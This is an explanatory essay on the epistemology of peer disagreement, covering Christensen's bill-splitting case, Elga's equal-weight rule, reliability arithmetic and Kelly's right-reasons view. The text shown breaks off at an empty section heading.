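# Equal weight and epistemic modesty: how far disagreement with peers and machines should lower trust in one's own judgement

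## What a disagreement between peers is

The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy that asks how far, if at all, you should change your mind when you learn that someone else has reached a different conclusion. It covers questions that have an answer, such as how much of a shared bill each diner owes, or whether Harry Truman decided to drop the atomic bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union, but not matters of taste. If the other person has evidence you lack, or knows the subject far better, you should move towards their view, and if they are drunk or guessing, you can keep your own. It is harder to know what to do when neither of you has a visible advantage. Philosophers call the other person in such a case your epistemic peer.

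The standard example comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You are one of five people splitting the bill after a meal. Everyone can see the total and agrees to add a 20 per cent tip and divide the whole evenly. You work out the share in your head and become highly confident that it is $43. A friend does the same sum in her head and becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two of you have done this many times before. You nearly always agree, and when you have disagreed she has been right as often as you. Neither of you is especially tired tonight or has had noticeably more wine or coffee than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual. Christensen concludes that you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

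A credence is a degree of belief, which philosophers write as a probability between 0 and 1. Before your friend spoke, your credence in $43 might have been 0.95 or higher. Afterwards, according to Christensen, it should be close to 0.5, with about as much on $45 and a little left for the chance that you both made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out that the compromise is between two people's confidence in each answer, not between the answers themselves. The disagreement therefore gives you no reason to believe that the share is $44. Some philosophers use only three attitudes: belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement, which means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim. In that scheme you would suspend judgement on whether the share is $43.

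Even if you are usually right, you may be right only about half the time when an equally reliable person disagrees with you. A person's reliability is the share of questions of a given kind that she answers correctly. Suppose that you and your friend are each 99 per cent reliable at splitting bills and that your errors are independent. Over 10,000 dinners, you will be right and she wrong about 99 times, she will be right and you wrong about 99 times, and you will both be wrong about once. You will therefore have the correct figure at just under half of the roughly 199 dinners where at least one of you makes a mistake. You could do this calculation before the bill arrives. Philosophers dispute whether it should still determine how confident you are once you have worked through the sum yourself and have the steps in mind.

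The total, the tip and the number of diners are your first-order evidence, the evidence that bears directly on the disputed question. A corrected total from the waiter would add to it. Your friend's answer leaves those facts unchanged, but it is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether your reasoning on the question was sound. Christensen illustrates the contrast with two examples. You learn something about tomorrow's rain from the evening weather report. A professor who reads a study showing that professors vastly overrate their own teaching learns nothing about what happens in his classroom, but he now has reason to be less sure that he is a brilliant teacher.

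Epistemologists call it higher-order defeat when you lose justification for a belief in this way, without learning anything that bears directly on the question. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) describes a weather forecaster who has plenty of good meteorological information but is dead drunk. Her forecast may be right, but nobody who can see that she is drunk should rely on it as usual, including the forecaster herself if she notices. The restaurant is a milder case, since your friend's answer is a sign only that at least one of you has made a mistake. It is also a less pure case of higher-order defeat, because your friend is good at sums and her answer is therefore some reason to think the share is $45, as it would be if you had never done the sum. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, treats a peer's dissent mainly as evidence about how well the original evidence supports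 your belief. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also evidence about the disputed question.

### Two definitions of a peer

Gary Gutting introduced the term "epistemic peer" in 1982 for people who are alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, added a condition about evidence. He counts two people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

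Elga counts a friend as your peer on a claim if you think that, supposing the two of you come to disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. He admits that this usage is nonstandard. His defence is that you might think your friend as clever, careful and well informed as anyone and still expect her to be the one in error if you disagree about the claim, and it would then be strange to call her your peer on it.

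Elga's example of Ann and Beth shows that someone can be a peer by Kelly's definition but not by Elga's. Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, and the claim at issue is that abortion is morally permissible. Suppose Ann grants that Beth is as intelligent, honest and thoughtful as she is and knows all the same arguments. By Kelly's definition, she is treating Beth as a peer. But the two have already discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights figure prominently in the correct ethical theory, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. Ann therefore expects that if they disagree about abortion, Beth will probably be the one who is mistaken, so by Elga's definition Beth is not her peer on this claim. (Philosophers dispute whether Ann may hold those earlier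 answers against Beth.) Two people can also be peers by Elga's definition but not by Kelly's. One doctor may have more background knowledge, while her colleague has more time to study the patient. If these advantages cancel out, the two are equally likely to be right, even though they differ in both knowledge and time.

Elga's condition "supposing the two of you come to disagree" is easy to overlook, but you can think someone is as likely as you to judge a question correctly and still think her much less likely to be right if the two of you disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Taylor, who knows the expert consensus on global warming about as well as you do and respects it as much. You think she is as likely as you to judge correctly whether global warming is happening. But if you heard that she denies it, you would put the chance that you are right and she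 is wrong at 95 per cent, because you are very sure of the claim and had expected her to accept it too. Janice and Danny, by contrast, are equally likely to be right even when they disagree. The two students know from long experience that when their answers to a mathematics problem differ, each is right 40 per cent of the time and both are wrong the remaining 20 per cent. Christensen built the same feature into the restaurant case by stipulating that your friend has been right as often as you when the two of you differed.

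The two senses also differ in when you make the comparison. In the encyclopedia's sense, you estimate the odds after you have made up your mind and before you hear from the other person, so your confidence in the claim can influence the estimate, as it does with Taylor. In Elga's sense, you first set aside your own reasoning about the claim. Much of the later argument is about which approach is right. Elga's sense is more useful for deciding how far to change your view. In that sense, an epistemic peer is someone you consider, before the dispute, as likely as you to be right on the question if the two of you disagree.

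The word "take" matters, because you can be wrong about who your peers are. Elga notes that misleading evidence can make it reasonable to think a wise adviser foolish, and that you should then go by your assessment of her even though it is incorrect. Exact equality must also be rare. Kelly compares it with height, since no two people are the same height by a strict enough standard, but many are by ordinary standards. More often you cannot tell how you compare with the other person, as when you and a neighbour disagree about next year's property tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests handling this like peer disagreement, since in both situations you have no good reason to think either party better placed. That seems right for a neighbour, and it makes the subject much broader than the strict definitions would. Two people can also be peers because they are equally bad at judging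 a question, but the literature is about people who are both likely to get the answer right.

### Believing, reporting and acting

At the restaurant you have to decide what to believe, what to tell the others, and how much money to put on the table. Discussions of disagreement often treat these as a single question, although the answers can differ.

The first question is about the credence you should have, which may differ from the one you do have. Christensen defends conciliationism, the view that you should move some way towards a disagreeing peer, but he told the philosophy interview site 3:16 AM that he suspected he was a bit more confident of that view than the view itself allows. The question is also ambiguous, since it could be about whether you respond reasonably to the disagreement or about whether the credence you end up with is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy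 illustrates the difference with Jack, who hears a bump in the night and concludes, against all his experience of old houses and pets, that there is an intruder either upstairs or downstairs. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. His response to the search is sensible, but his new belief is still unreasonable because it rests on an unreasonable one. Similarly, someone who misread the evidence badly and then gave a peer's opinion its proper weight may have responded well to the disagreement and still hold a credence that the whole of the evidence does not support.

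Reporting is different because other people use what you tell them. Your impression is your credence based only on your own reading of the evidence. In the restaurant, your impression still favours $43 after your credence has fallen to about a half, and telling the table "I got $43" is still true and useful. But if the other three diners hear your figure before they finish their own sums and repeat it instead, the table has four votes for $43 and only one calculation. Elga says that with many peers, it matters how independently they reached their conclusions. He also mentions a free-rider problem, which Christian List and Philip Pettit had explored. If your peers' combined opinion is a better guide than your own thinking, you may be tempted to skip the thinking. So there is a case for announcing your impression even when you no longer believe it, provided that your listeners know it is your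 impression and not your credence.

There is no equivalent of suspending judgement when you have to act. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor named Laksha must choose between surgery and continued medication, and she and all her colleagues agree that it is too close to call. She should suspend judgement on which option is best, but if she spends days investigating, her patient goes without surgery for those days, and she has in effect made a choice. Two possibilities can also be equally likely without being equally good to act on. If your share of the bill is equally likely to be $43 or $45, you might well put down $45, because overpaying by two dollars is less awkward than leaving the table short.

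Christensen gives a medical example with higher stakes. Two doctors in the same practice study the same patient. One has a credence of 0.65 in theory A of the illness and 0.35 in theory B, and her colleague has the reverse. Each theory calls for a different treatment, the patient can't have both, and the treatment for theory A is excruciatingly painful. If the first doctor keeps her credence at 0.65, she should prescribe the painful treatment, because it gives the patient the better chance of living. If her colleague's opinion moves her to 0.5, and each treatment works equally well when its theory is true, then the two offer the same chance and the pain is a reason to choose the other. A change in credence can therefore reverse a decision. The word "deference" may mean adopting another person's judgement as your own belief or only acting on it, as a junior doctor can do while privately unconvinced.

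### Where the debate came from

The ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus listed disagreement among the standard reasons to suspend judgement. He argued that ordinary people and philosophers fall into disputes that nobody can decide, so we can neither accept nor reject what is in dispute. The modern starting point is a passage in *The Methods of Ethics* by the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, which Kelly quotes at length. Sidgwick reasoned that if another person's judgement directly conflicts with mine, at least one of us must be wrong. If I have no more reason to suspect the error in the other mind than in my own, comparing the two judgements reduces me to "a state of neutrality". He concluded that we cannot be certain of a belief while such a conflict lasts.

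Sidgwick's condition requires only that I have no reason to think the other person worse placed than I am. I don't have to establish that they are my equal, so the condition covers strangers as well as old friends with known track records. The passage also makes a weaker claim, that dissent removes certainty, and a stronger one, that it should bring me to a neutral midpoint. I can accept the first and deny the second, because someone who drops from complete certainty to a credence of 0.9 has lost her certainty but is still far from neutral.

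For much of the twentieth century the question came up mainly in the philosophy of religion, where writers asked whether a believer should lose confidence because many traditions contradict her own. Peter van Inwagen argued in 1996 that nearly everyone, including philosophers and voters, is in the believer's position about something. Four papers from 2005 to 2007 shaped most of the later debate. Kelly argued that a peer's dissent does not by itself make it unreasonable to keep your belief. Richard Feldman's "Epistemological Puzzles about Disagreement" drew what Lougheed (2019) calls a highly sceptical conclusion, that you should suspend judgement on any belief that you find a peer disputes. Christensen argued for moving a significant distance towards the peer's view, and Elga for giving the peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. The circle was small at first, and Kelly, Christensen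 and Elga each thank the other two in their acknowledgements. In 2018 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described the field as "a mere infant" compared with its other topics.

Conciliationism is the family of views on which peer disagreement requires you to move some way towards the other party. The best known is the equal-weight view, on which a disagreeing peer's judgement should count as much as your own. A steadfast view allows you, at least sometimes, to keep your credence unchanged. On the right-reasons view, only a party who read the evidence correctly may do so. On the extra-weight view, you should move towards your peer but less than halfway, because your own assessment counts for more with you. On the total-evidence view, you must weigh the peer's dissent together with the original first-order evidence. On the justificationist view, the right response depends on how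 strongly justified your belief was before the dispute. Strong modesty is furthest from the steadfast view and holds that your credence should almost wholly follow the balance of opinion among your peers and superiors.

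## The equal-weight view and its main arguments

Counting a peer's judgement as much as your own does not settle what to do when you know something about how the dispute arose, or when the other person is nearly but not quite your equal. Elga's rule covers both cases. When someone disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you gave beforehand to being right if such a disagreement arose. At the restaurant, you expected that you and your friend would be equally likely to be right if your answers differed, so you should still think so now that they do.

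### Elga's rule

Elga uses "beforehand" to mean setting aside your own reasoning on the disputed question, and whatever you know of the other person's, while keeping the rest of your beliefs. It need not mean earlier in time, because you may have made up your mind about free will years before you met the friend who disputes it, when you had no opinion of her. He compares this with asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez apart from what the tabloids say, when you have also met her in person. You can answer without identifying a time when you had met her but not yet read the tabloids.

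"Such a disagreement" covers the circumstances in which you disagree. Suppose heat muddles your friend's thinking but not yours, and you were 80 per cent confident beforehand that if the two of you disagreed in very hot weather, she would be the one in error. If you then disagree in very hot weather, you should be 80 per cent confident that she is mistaken, even if you rate her as your equal on an ordinary day. Elga also lets you consider how much scratch paper each of you had, how sure each of you felt, and whether the sum involves carrying many 1s, which matters if your friend tends to forget them. He excludes the detailed steps that led you to your answer. If those steps counted as a circumstance, you would have to work through the problem to estimate who would be right about it, and the rule would reduce to the truism that you should take account of everything you have learned. Much of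 the later criticism is about this exclusion, whose general form philosophers call Independence.

The rule also covers parties who are not equals, so the name "equal weight" fits only the special case of peers. If you thought beforehand that a senior colleague would be right in 70 per cent of your disagreements and you in the other 30, your credence in your own answer should fall to 0.3 when you disagree. Elga even applies the rule to your own past opinions. If you now reject a philosophical theory that you accepted years ago, your old acceptance should lower your confidence in rejecting it to the extent that you would expect your earlier self to be right in a dispute of this sort. That may be a large extent if you have changed your mind about little else, but it will be much smaller if you have been through a religious conversion since then.

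In a note, Elga gives a more general version, on which your credence in a claim should equal the credence you would have given it beforehand, supposing that you and your adviser would evaluate it as you both now have. This version also applies when the adviser agrees with you or suspends judgement. If two people are each right nine times in ten about yes-or-no questions and err independently, an answer they share is correct about 99 per cent of the time, so agreement should make you more confident. Neither version specifies how highly to rate an adviser. Elga sets that problem aside as too large and too dependent on the subject, since you judge dentists, mathematicians and gossipy neighbours differently.

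### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no question

Take a question with two possible answers that are equally likely at the outset. You answer questions of this kind correctly with probability *r*, the other person does so with probability *s*, and your errors are independent of hers. The chance that you are right and she is wrong is *r*(1 − *s*), and the chance that she is right and you are wrong is *s*(1 − *r*). In every other case you are both right or both wrong, and so you agree. Once you learn that you disagree, only the two cases of disagreement remain, and the probability that you are the one who is right is

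*r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *r*)].

| Your reliability | Her reliability | You right, she wrong | She right, you wrong | Probability that you are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 | about 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.19 | about 0.17 |

In the last row, you are a decent judge, right 80 per cent of the time. But you are wrong on one question in five and she is wrong on only one in twenty, so when exactly one of you is wrong, it is usually you. In the middle row, you are the better judge, but your confidence should still fall from 0.9 to about 0.69.

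People with the same training often make the same mistakes, so their errors are often not independent. This makes no difference when the two parties are equally reliable. If *b* is the chance that both are right, then you alone are right with probability *r* − *b* and she alone is right with probability *s* − *b*. These are equal whenever *r* equals *s*, for any *b*. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, takes an example of this kind from Brandon Carey. Two copy-editors agree and are right about 80 per cent of their texts, agree and are wrong about 10 per cent, and disagree about the remaining 10 per cent, where each is right half the time. Justin puts an editor's initial confidence at 0.8, though the figures imply 0.85, since she is also right in half of the disagreements. Her confidence should fall to 0.5 when she learns that her colleague disagrees.

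When two people are not equally reliable, correlation between their errors favours the better judge. Suppose you are right 90 per cent of the time and a colleague is right 80 per cent of the time. You are both right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent if your errors were independent. You are then right in about 86 per cent of your disagreements, because she makes many of the same mistakes as you, and shared mistakes don't produce disagreements.

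The rule "go to a half whenever a peer disagrees" also assumes even odds at the outset. If seven in ten patients with certain symptoms have illness A, and two doctors who are equally good at recognising both candidate illnesses disagree about a patient, their opinions cancel out and the credence in A should return to 0.7. Elga's general version of the equal-weight view gives this result rather than a half.

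Christensen argues for the midpoint using his example of the two doctors with opposite credences. Suppose you are one of them and know from long experience that your colleague's reasoning is slightly more reliable than yours. Christensen thinks you should treat the patient for her diagnosis, as you would want if you were the patient. That makes sense only if you should move more than halfway towards her credence. If her small advantage takes you past the midpoint, there is little reason to stop short of it when she has no advantage.

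### Bootstrapping, instruments and error

The formula tells you how confident to be if you keep your earlier estimate of reliability. An opponent can reply that you have since thought about the question and now have reason to revise that estimate. Elga's main argument is that revising it in your own favour leads to an absurdity. Suppose you and a friend watch a race between Horse A and Horse B, and you regard her as exactly as good a judge of races as you are. You become confident that A won, and she becomes equally confident that B did. If it were reasonable for you to be 70 per cent confident that you are right, you would have evidence that you called this race correctly and she did not, and therefore some evidence that you are the better judge.

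Suppose you and your friend go on to judge a long series of races and never learn the results. If you should be 70 per cent confident in your own verdict at every disagreement, after 20 disagreements you should be about 95 per cent sure that your friend has made more of the mistakes (treating the races as independent). After a hundred you should be almost certain. You would have learned that you are the better judge merely by noting how often she disagrees with you. Elga calls this bootstrapping, a term from an older debate about whether a person could establish that her colour vision is reliable by looking at red walls and noting each time that the wall looks red and is red. The same argument rules out giving your own verdict less weight than a peer's. Elga also applies it to the right-reasons view, which allows only the person who judged the evidence better to hold firm. Even if you have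 called the races far more accurately than your friend, comparing your verdicts with hers gives you no evidence of it.

David Enoch, whose reply Justin discusses, accepts the consequence. He argues that you cannot step outside your own beliefs, so when a peer denies something you believe, you are comparing her belief with what you take to be a fact. He concludes that you may lower your trust in both of you, but more sharply in her. He sees the complaint about bootstrapping as one instance of a general demand that we trust ourselves no more than our track records warrant, and he thinks this demand leads to scepticism. Justin answers that Enoch counts the disagreement twice, as a reason to doubt the belief and as a reason to trust the peer less. This may not be a fault, since one observation can properly lower your trust in two things. Justin's better answer is that you can trust your faculties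 in general, knowing that they sometimes fail, and still respond to a sign that someone has made a mistake on this occasion.

Elga extends the argument from races to any claim that two people judge on shared evidence, but the extension is less secure. At the racetrack you have little to compare except the verdicts. When you disagree about an argument, you can recheck its steps, and if you find a mistake in your friend's reasoning, you have learned more than that she disagrees. Elga would say that your recheck is as open to doubt as your original verdict, but his opponents deny this.

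Kelly rejects the equal-weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, but he begins with the cases that make it attractive. In one, your thermometer reads 68 degrees and mine reads 72, and the two have been equally reliable in the past. It would be unreasonable for you to go on believing that it is 68 degrees just because that thermometer is yours. In another, two equally attentive and well-sighted spectators see different winners in a very close race, and he reports that many people find it obvious that both should suspend judgement. It is natural to expect the same of two jurors who have heard the same trial.

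Christensen makes a similar comparison with two watches of the same make, both a year old, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. He uses it to answer the suggestion that a peer's dissent shows she is unreliable on this question, since you think she has reached the wrong conclusion. The suggestion is partly right, because when your friend's watch differs from yours, you have reason to trust hers less than before. But you have the same reason to trust yours less.

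Someone might object that a watch is not part of you, whereas you have to judge a dispute from your own point of view and beliefs. Christensen replies with two meteorologists who have the same data, training and track record. They ask in advance who would be more likely to be mistaken if one of them put the chance of rain at 55 per cent and the other at 45. Each would say that both were equally likely to be. They then do their analyses and arrive at those figures. Suppose you are the one who said 55. You now have a persuasive line of reasoning in mind, but you already knew you would when you judged that you were both equally likely to be mistaken. The feeling of having good reasons therefore can't show that the other meteorologist is more likely to be wrong. Whether the reasons themselves could show this, if they really are good, is a further question.

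Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, borrows a perceptual case from Richard Feldman. Two people with comparable eyesight look out of a window, and one sees a person in a blue coat in the quad while the other sees nobody. Bogardus thinks each should give the other's report equal weight, as they would with two clocks. He also thinks arguments such as Elga's would lose much or all of their force without our intuitions about cases like these. If he is right, the view is best supported for perception and arithmetic, and its extension to philosophy or politics depends on how closely disputes there resemble these simpler cases.

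Christensen's other argument is that because we have limited evidence and do not always respond well to it, another person's dissent is an opportunity to catch an error. He imagines a doctor who has just worked out a patient's dosage when she learns that someone earlier gave her a drug that causes 99 per cent of people to make mistakes in tasks like this. According to Christensen, she must have somebody check the dosage before she hands over the prescription, even if she is in the other 1 per cent, because she can no longer reasonably be confident in her figure. A peer's dissent is weaker evidence of the same kind, but dissent from many people can be very strong evidence. Christensen argues that an ordinary diner who sticks to $43 when 17 expert mental calculators all say $45 is being irrational, even if $43 is correct.

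When a peer actually disagrees with you, it becomes more probable that you have gone wrong on this occasion. The possibility of disagreement is no new evidence about your answer, because you knew of it all along. Christensen admits that the result is odd, because you may have to give up a conclusion that your original evidence fully supported. A perfect reasoner who was certain of her own perfection would not have to do this, but none of us is in her position. Suppose you read the evidence correctly, your friend misreads it, and neither of you changes your view. On Christensen's account, you have both made a mistake by not changing your view, and your friend has made a second by misreading the evidence. This argument shows that you should lower your confidence, but not by how much. Someone who drops from 0.95 to 0.8 has also taken account of the possibility of error, so the case for equal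 weight also needs the symmetry between the parties.

### A share larger than the whole bill

Christensen himself supplies the best-known apparent counterexample. Suppose your friend becomes confident that each person's share is $450, which is more than the entire bill. You should hardly lose any confidence in $43, let alone give $450 anything like equal credence. Yet your friend's track record is the same as before. If you dismiss her answer because "$450 can't be right", you seem to be relying on the very reasoning that is in dispute.

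Christensen uses a lottery example to show that being very confident is not enough to justify ignoring a friend who disagrees. There are a million tickets, and each bears three six-digit numbers that the holder must add up to get the number that enters the draw. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket, compare the total with the winning number in the newspaper, and find no match. She does the same and announces that she has won. You were almost certain that the ticket had lost, but if you can rule out a joke, you should now be far less sure.

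How much less depends on the error rates. Suppose that each of you adds correctly 99 times in 100, and that a wrong total is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. The ticket may have won (about 1 in a million) and you made an error (about 1 in 100). Or it may have lost and she made an error (about 1 in 100), with her wrong total happening to match the winning number (about 1 in a million). These are about equally likely, so your credence that the ticket lost should drop from nearly 1 to about a half.

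Christensen explains the difference by the kind of reasoning behind each answer. You rejected $450 by comparing it with the total, a check that is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and your friend probably did not make that check. If you had got $450 yourself and then made the check, you would have rejected your own answer. So you are favouring a reliable method over a less reliable one, whoever used it. He adds a case to show that the difference does not depend on how obvious an answer seems. Two people have the rare ability to "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, and both are very occasionally wrong. When they disagree about a number, each should become less confident, even though the answer still seems obvious to each of them.

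Elga's explanation uses the circumstances of the disagreement. In his version of the case, your answer is $28 and your friend's is $280, which strikes you as insane. Before doing the sum, you would probably have said that if you disagreed and found her answer insane, you would be much more likely to be right. Under his rule, you should therefore favour your own answer. But if she finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has had to concede about half the time in such disputes, Elga says you should regard the two answers as equally likely.

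Bogardus rejects both explanations. He doubts that Christensen has set your reasoning aside, because you know that you checked the answer against the total only by remembering or introspecting that reasoning. And your friend might have made the same check, which would remove the difference between you but leave her answer just as unbelievable. Against Elga, he holds that $450 is obviously false, so you should not give it equal weight, whatever your track record.

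He supports this with a case about pain. A neuroscientist has connected your brain to Jones's so that you both have the same bodily sensations and are equally good at describing them. If you notice a fleeting sensation that may have been a pain or an itch, and Jones disagrees about which it was, you should take her report as seriously as yours. But if you feel fierce pain and she reports none, you should not doubt that you are in pain.

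Bogardus's own explanation is that you "just see" some truths, while for others you depend on a report from your faculties. Your answer of $43 for a share comes from a calculation that relies on memory, so you should weigh it against your friend's answer as you would weigh two thermometer readings. But you just see that a share of this bill is not $450, just as you see that two and two make four. If your friend does not see this, she lacks evidence that you have. If she does see it, either she does not really disagree with you, or something has gone wrong with her thinking and she is not your peer on this occasion. In each case, the conditions for equal weight do not hold.

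This account fits pain well, because it is hard to imagine being wrong about severe pain. It fits arithmetic less well, because you can't always tell whether you see that an answer is right or only seem to. The people who "see" primes feel just as sure when they are wrong. Bogardus even suggests that you can see on reflection that the equal-weight view is true, and so may keep believing it even though able philosophers reject it, but those philosophers could claim the same for their own views.

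An advantage of Elga's explanation is that you can test it against a record. If half of the answers you had dismissed as impossible turned out to be correct, you would have good reason to stop trusting your sense of the impossible. The explanation is not enough for the case in which your friend also made the check, but Christensen later added what was missing, in work that Justin describes. When a disagreement is this extreme, an honest slip is less likely than one party joking, lying, being drugged or paying off a lost bet, and you can usually rule these out more easily for yourself than for her. Elga's rule can accommodate this, because you could have judged before the bill came how likely such explanations would be if she ever named an absurd figure.

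### What the view must claim

One critic has written the conciliatory view's "obituary" and another has declared that there is "no hope" for it. Justin defends it by separating four claims that its supporters tend to conflate. Justin defines peers as people who are equally well placed to have accurate beliefs on the question, which is not the same as being equally rational. For example, you and a colleague named Rory copy-edit the same article under a strict style guide, and you count 76 mistakes where Rory counts 70. If you started from different assumptions, you might both be rational in reaching different totals, but the article has only one correct total. The view therefore does not need the strong claim that a body of evidence permits only one rational response.

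He adds Independence, the principle that your reasons for dismissing Rory's dissent must not come from the reasoning that the dissent calls into question. His Equal Weight claim is narrower than the usual slogan, since it requires only that you regard your belief and Rory's as equally likely to be correct. To reach the conciliatory conclusion, you also need what Justin calls First-Order Import, the claim that doubt about your belief should change the belief itself. Without it, you could admit that the two counts are equally likely to be right and stay just as confident that there were 76 mistakes. Philosophers call this kind of mismatch epistemic akrasia.

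The separation is useful because many objections concern only First-Order Import. Critics complain, for example, that conciliation makes you ignore evidence, or that some ways of averaging credences leave you with an incoherent set. These problems concern higher-order evidence in general or one particular formula. Justin concludes that if higher-order evidence should affect first-order belief, the conciliatory view probably follows. A critic who stands by $43 then has to explain why the drugged doctor should not stand by her dosage. Justin does not try to prove that higher-order evidence should affect first-order belief, which some epistemologists deny and others treat as a dilemma. He also concedes that the view would probably fail if higher-order evidence had only a very small effect on belief, so his defence does not by itself establish a move to the midpoint.

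Justin also answers an objection from Lasonen-Aarnio. She argues that if you must regard your credence and a peer's as equally likely to be right, whatever the two turn out to be, then you must regard all possible credences as equally likely to be right before anyone has disagreed. That would be hard to justify. He replies that the requirement applies only to actual disagreements, and the formula for yes-or-no questions supports his reply. Someone with a reliability of 0.9 can be 90 per cent confident, and her confidence falls to a half only if an equally reliable person disagrees.

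### Evidence or accountability

Even people who agree that you should move towards a peer's view may disagree about why. Fabienne Peter argued in 2013 that the requirement comes from the relationship between people who deliberate as equals. They are accountable to one another, and a peer's claim gives you a reason, distinct from the evidence about the question, to revise your belief. She drew on Stephen Darwall's account of moral demands. If someone is standing on your foot, you can point out that pain is bad, but you can also tell him to get off, which treats him as someone who owes you compliance.

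Chaturvedi and Kashyap, in *Conciliation without Command*, agree that you should often conciliate but think that evidence explains why. In both of their examples, Gargi, an expert logician, has a credence of 0.9 that a conclusion follows from its premises. In the first, an equally good logician has a credence of 0.1. In the second, nobody disagrees, but Gargi learns that she has taken a drug that makes her right only half the time, however confident she feels. She should move to 0.5 in both cases. She is not accountable to a drug, so accountability cannot explain why she should change her credence in the second case, and Chaturvedi and Kashyap see no need to use it to explain the first.

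Defenders of the equal-weight view also consider peers who are dead or out of reach. Suppose you discover that a colleague, as reliable as you, once worked on your question and reached the opposite conclusion without knowing that you were interested in it. On this view, you should lose about as much confidence as if she were in the room, even though she can't hold you to account.

Peter's account also neglects part of the evidence, they argue, because a peer's answer is evidence for that answer as well as against yours. In their example, a mathematics test offers the options 23, 25, 28 and 29. You choose 28 and your peer chooses 25. You should then think 25 more likely than 23 or 29. Suppose that each of you is right 90 per cent of the time, and that errors are independent and fall evenly on the wrong options. If you knew only that she had rejected 28, your credence in 28 should fall to about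 0.48, with about 0.17 on each of the other options. Once you know that she chose 25, your credence in 25 should rise to about 0.48 as well, leaving about 0.02 each for 23 and 29.

These arguments show that you can have sufficient reason to conciliate even when nobody is in a position to demand it. A live opponent might still give you an additional reason, since two reasons can support the same change of belief. Chaturvedi and Kashyap rely on simplicity on this point. Drawing on Will Fleisher's work on shared practices of inquiry, they allow that co-authors, or scientists in the same field, may have a different kind of obligation, as part of their roles, to answer one another's objections. A scientist who lowered her credence to a half and then refused to discuss the matter would have responded properly to the evidence, but she might still have failed her colleague.

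## Views on which your own reasoning keeps its weight

Before your friend names her figure, you have no reason to expect that she, rather than you, will be wrong. On the equal-weight view, you must still treat the two of you alike after you disagree. Critics reply that you have both studied the evidence in the meantime, and that one of you may have read it correctly while the other did not.

### The right-reasons view

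Kelly argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that it begs the question to assume a perfect symmetry between peers. He accepts that you are no cleverer, better informed or better at reasoning than your peer. But whether you should trust her verdict also depends on how well she has weighed the evidence on this occasion, and you think she has weighed it badly. You can think so and still regard her as your peer, just as one of two equally skilled chess players sometimes beats the other easily. To keep your belief, you need to assume only that you have done better than she has this time.

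When you and a peer disagree, each of you can make the same case against the other. On Kelly's right-reasons view, the reasonable response depends on which of you, if either, is right about what the evidence supports. If you read the evidence correctly, you may keep your belief, and holding firm may even be the only reasonable response. If you misread it, your belief was unreasonable before your peer spoke and still is.

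Kelly supports it with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle that has long divided philosophers. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Kelly imagines a world with exactly our arguments about the puzzle, but where everyone who has studied it happens to favour taking one box. He doubts that a student who has mastered the arguments should reach a different conclusion there than in our world, since the arguments are the same. Whether a view has any living defenders can depend on accidents, such as a tyrant having killed them all. Kelly concludes that only the strength of a dissenter's reasons should worry you, and you can assess that yourself.

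The tyrant example shows that unanimity is sometimes worthless as evidence, but a defender of equal weight can accept that. Kelly stipulates that the agreement in his imagined world has no deep explanation. A student who knew this could ignore the agreement, but she would not normally know it. If a hundred able people had worked through the arguments separately and all favoured taking one box, their agreement would be some evidence of where the arguments lead, unless she could be sure of working that out herself.

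By 2010 Kelly had given up the right-reasons view. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he asks you to imagine that you are a mathematician who has proved a conjecture nobody else could settle. The proof is sound, you recognise this, and you are practically certain of the result. A colleague whose judgement you respect studies the proof carefully and tells you it is unsound. A second, a third and a fourth independently say the same, until the whole profession is against you. Kelly thinks you could not reasonably stay practically certain. But then the first colleague's verdict must count for something too. Otherwise you could ignore it, go to the second colleague just as confident as before, ignore his verdict for the same reason, and do the same with everyone else in the profession.

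Kelly had earlier suspected that if you already have all the evidence behind a peer's opinion, adding the opinion would count the same evidence twice. He now holds that the opinion is evidence about whether you have judged that evidence well. To give it no weight, you would have to be certain that your peer made the mistake, and Kelly thinks such certainty is unreasonable even when your peer did make it.

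Michael Titelbaum defended the right-reasons view again in 2015, and Justin lists him among the critics who think conciliation violates a true principle of rationality. Titelbaum starts from the principle that you can't rationally hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids you to hold it. Suppose your evidence requires you to believe the conjecture, but your colleagues' testimony could make it rational for you to think the evidence forbids this. You would then have to abandon a belief that rationality requires, or keep it while believing that rationality forbids it. Titelbaum concludes that testimony cannot make such a mistake rational, because mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality.

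A defender of equal weight will deny that you must still believe the conjecture after your colleagues have spoken, because their opinions are new evidence. If the argument lets you keep your belief when one colleague disagrees, it also seems to let you keep it when the whole profession does, a result Kelly later rejected.

### The total-evidence view

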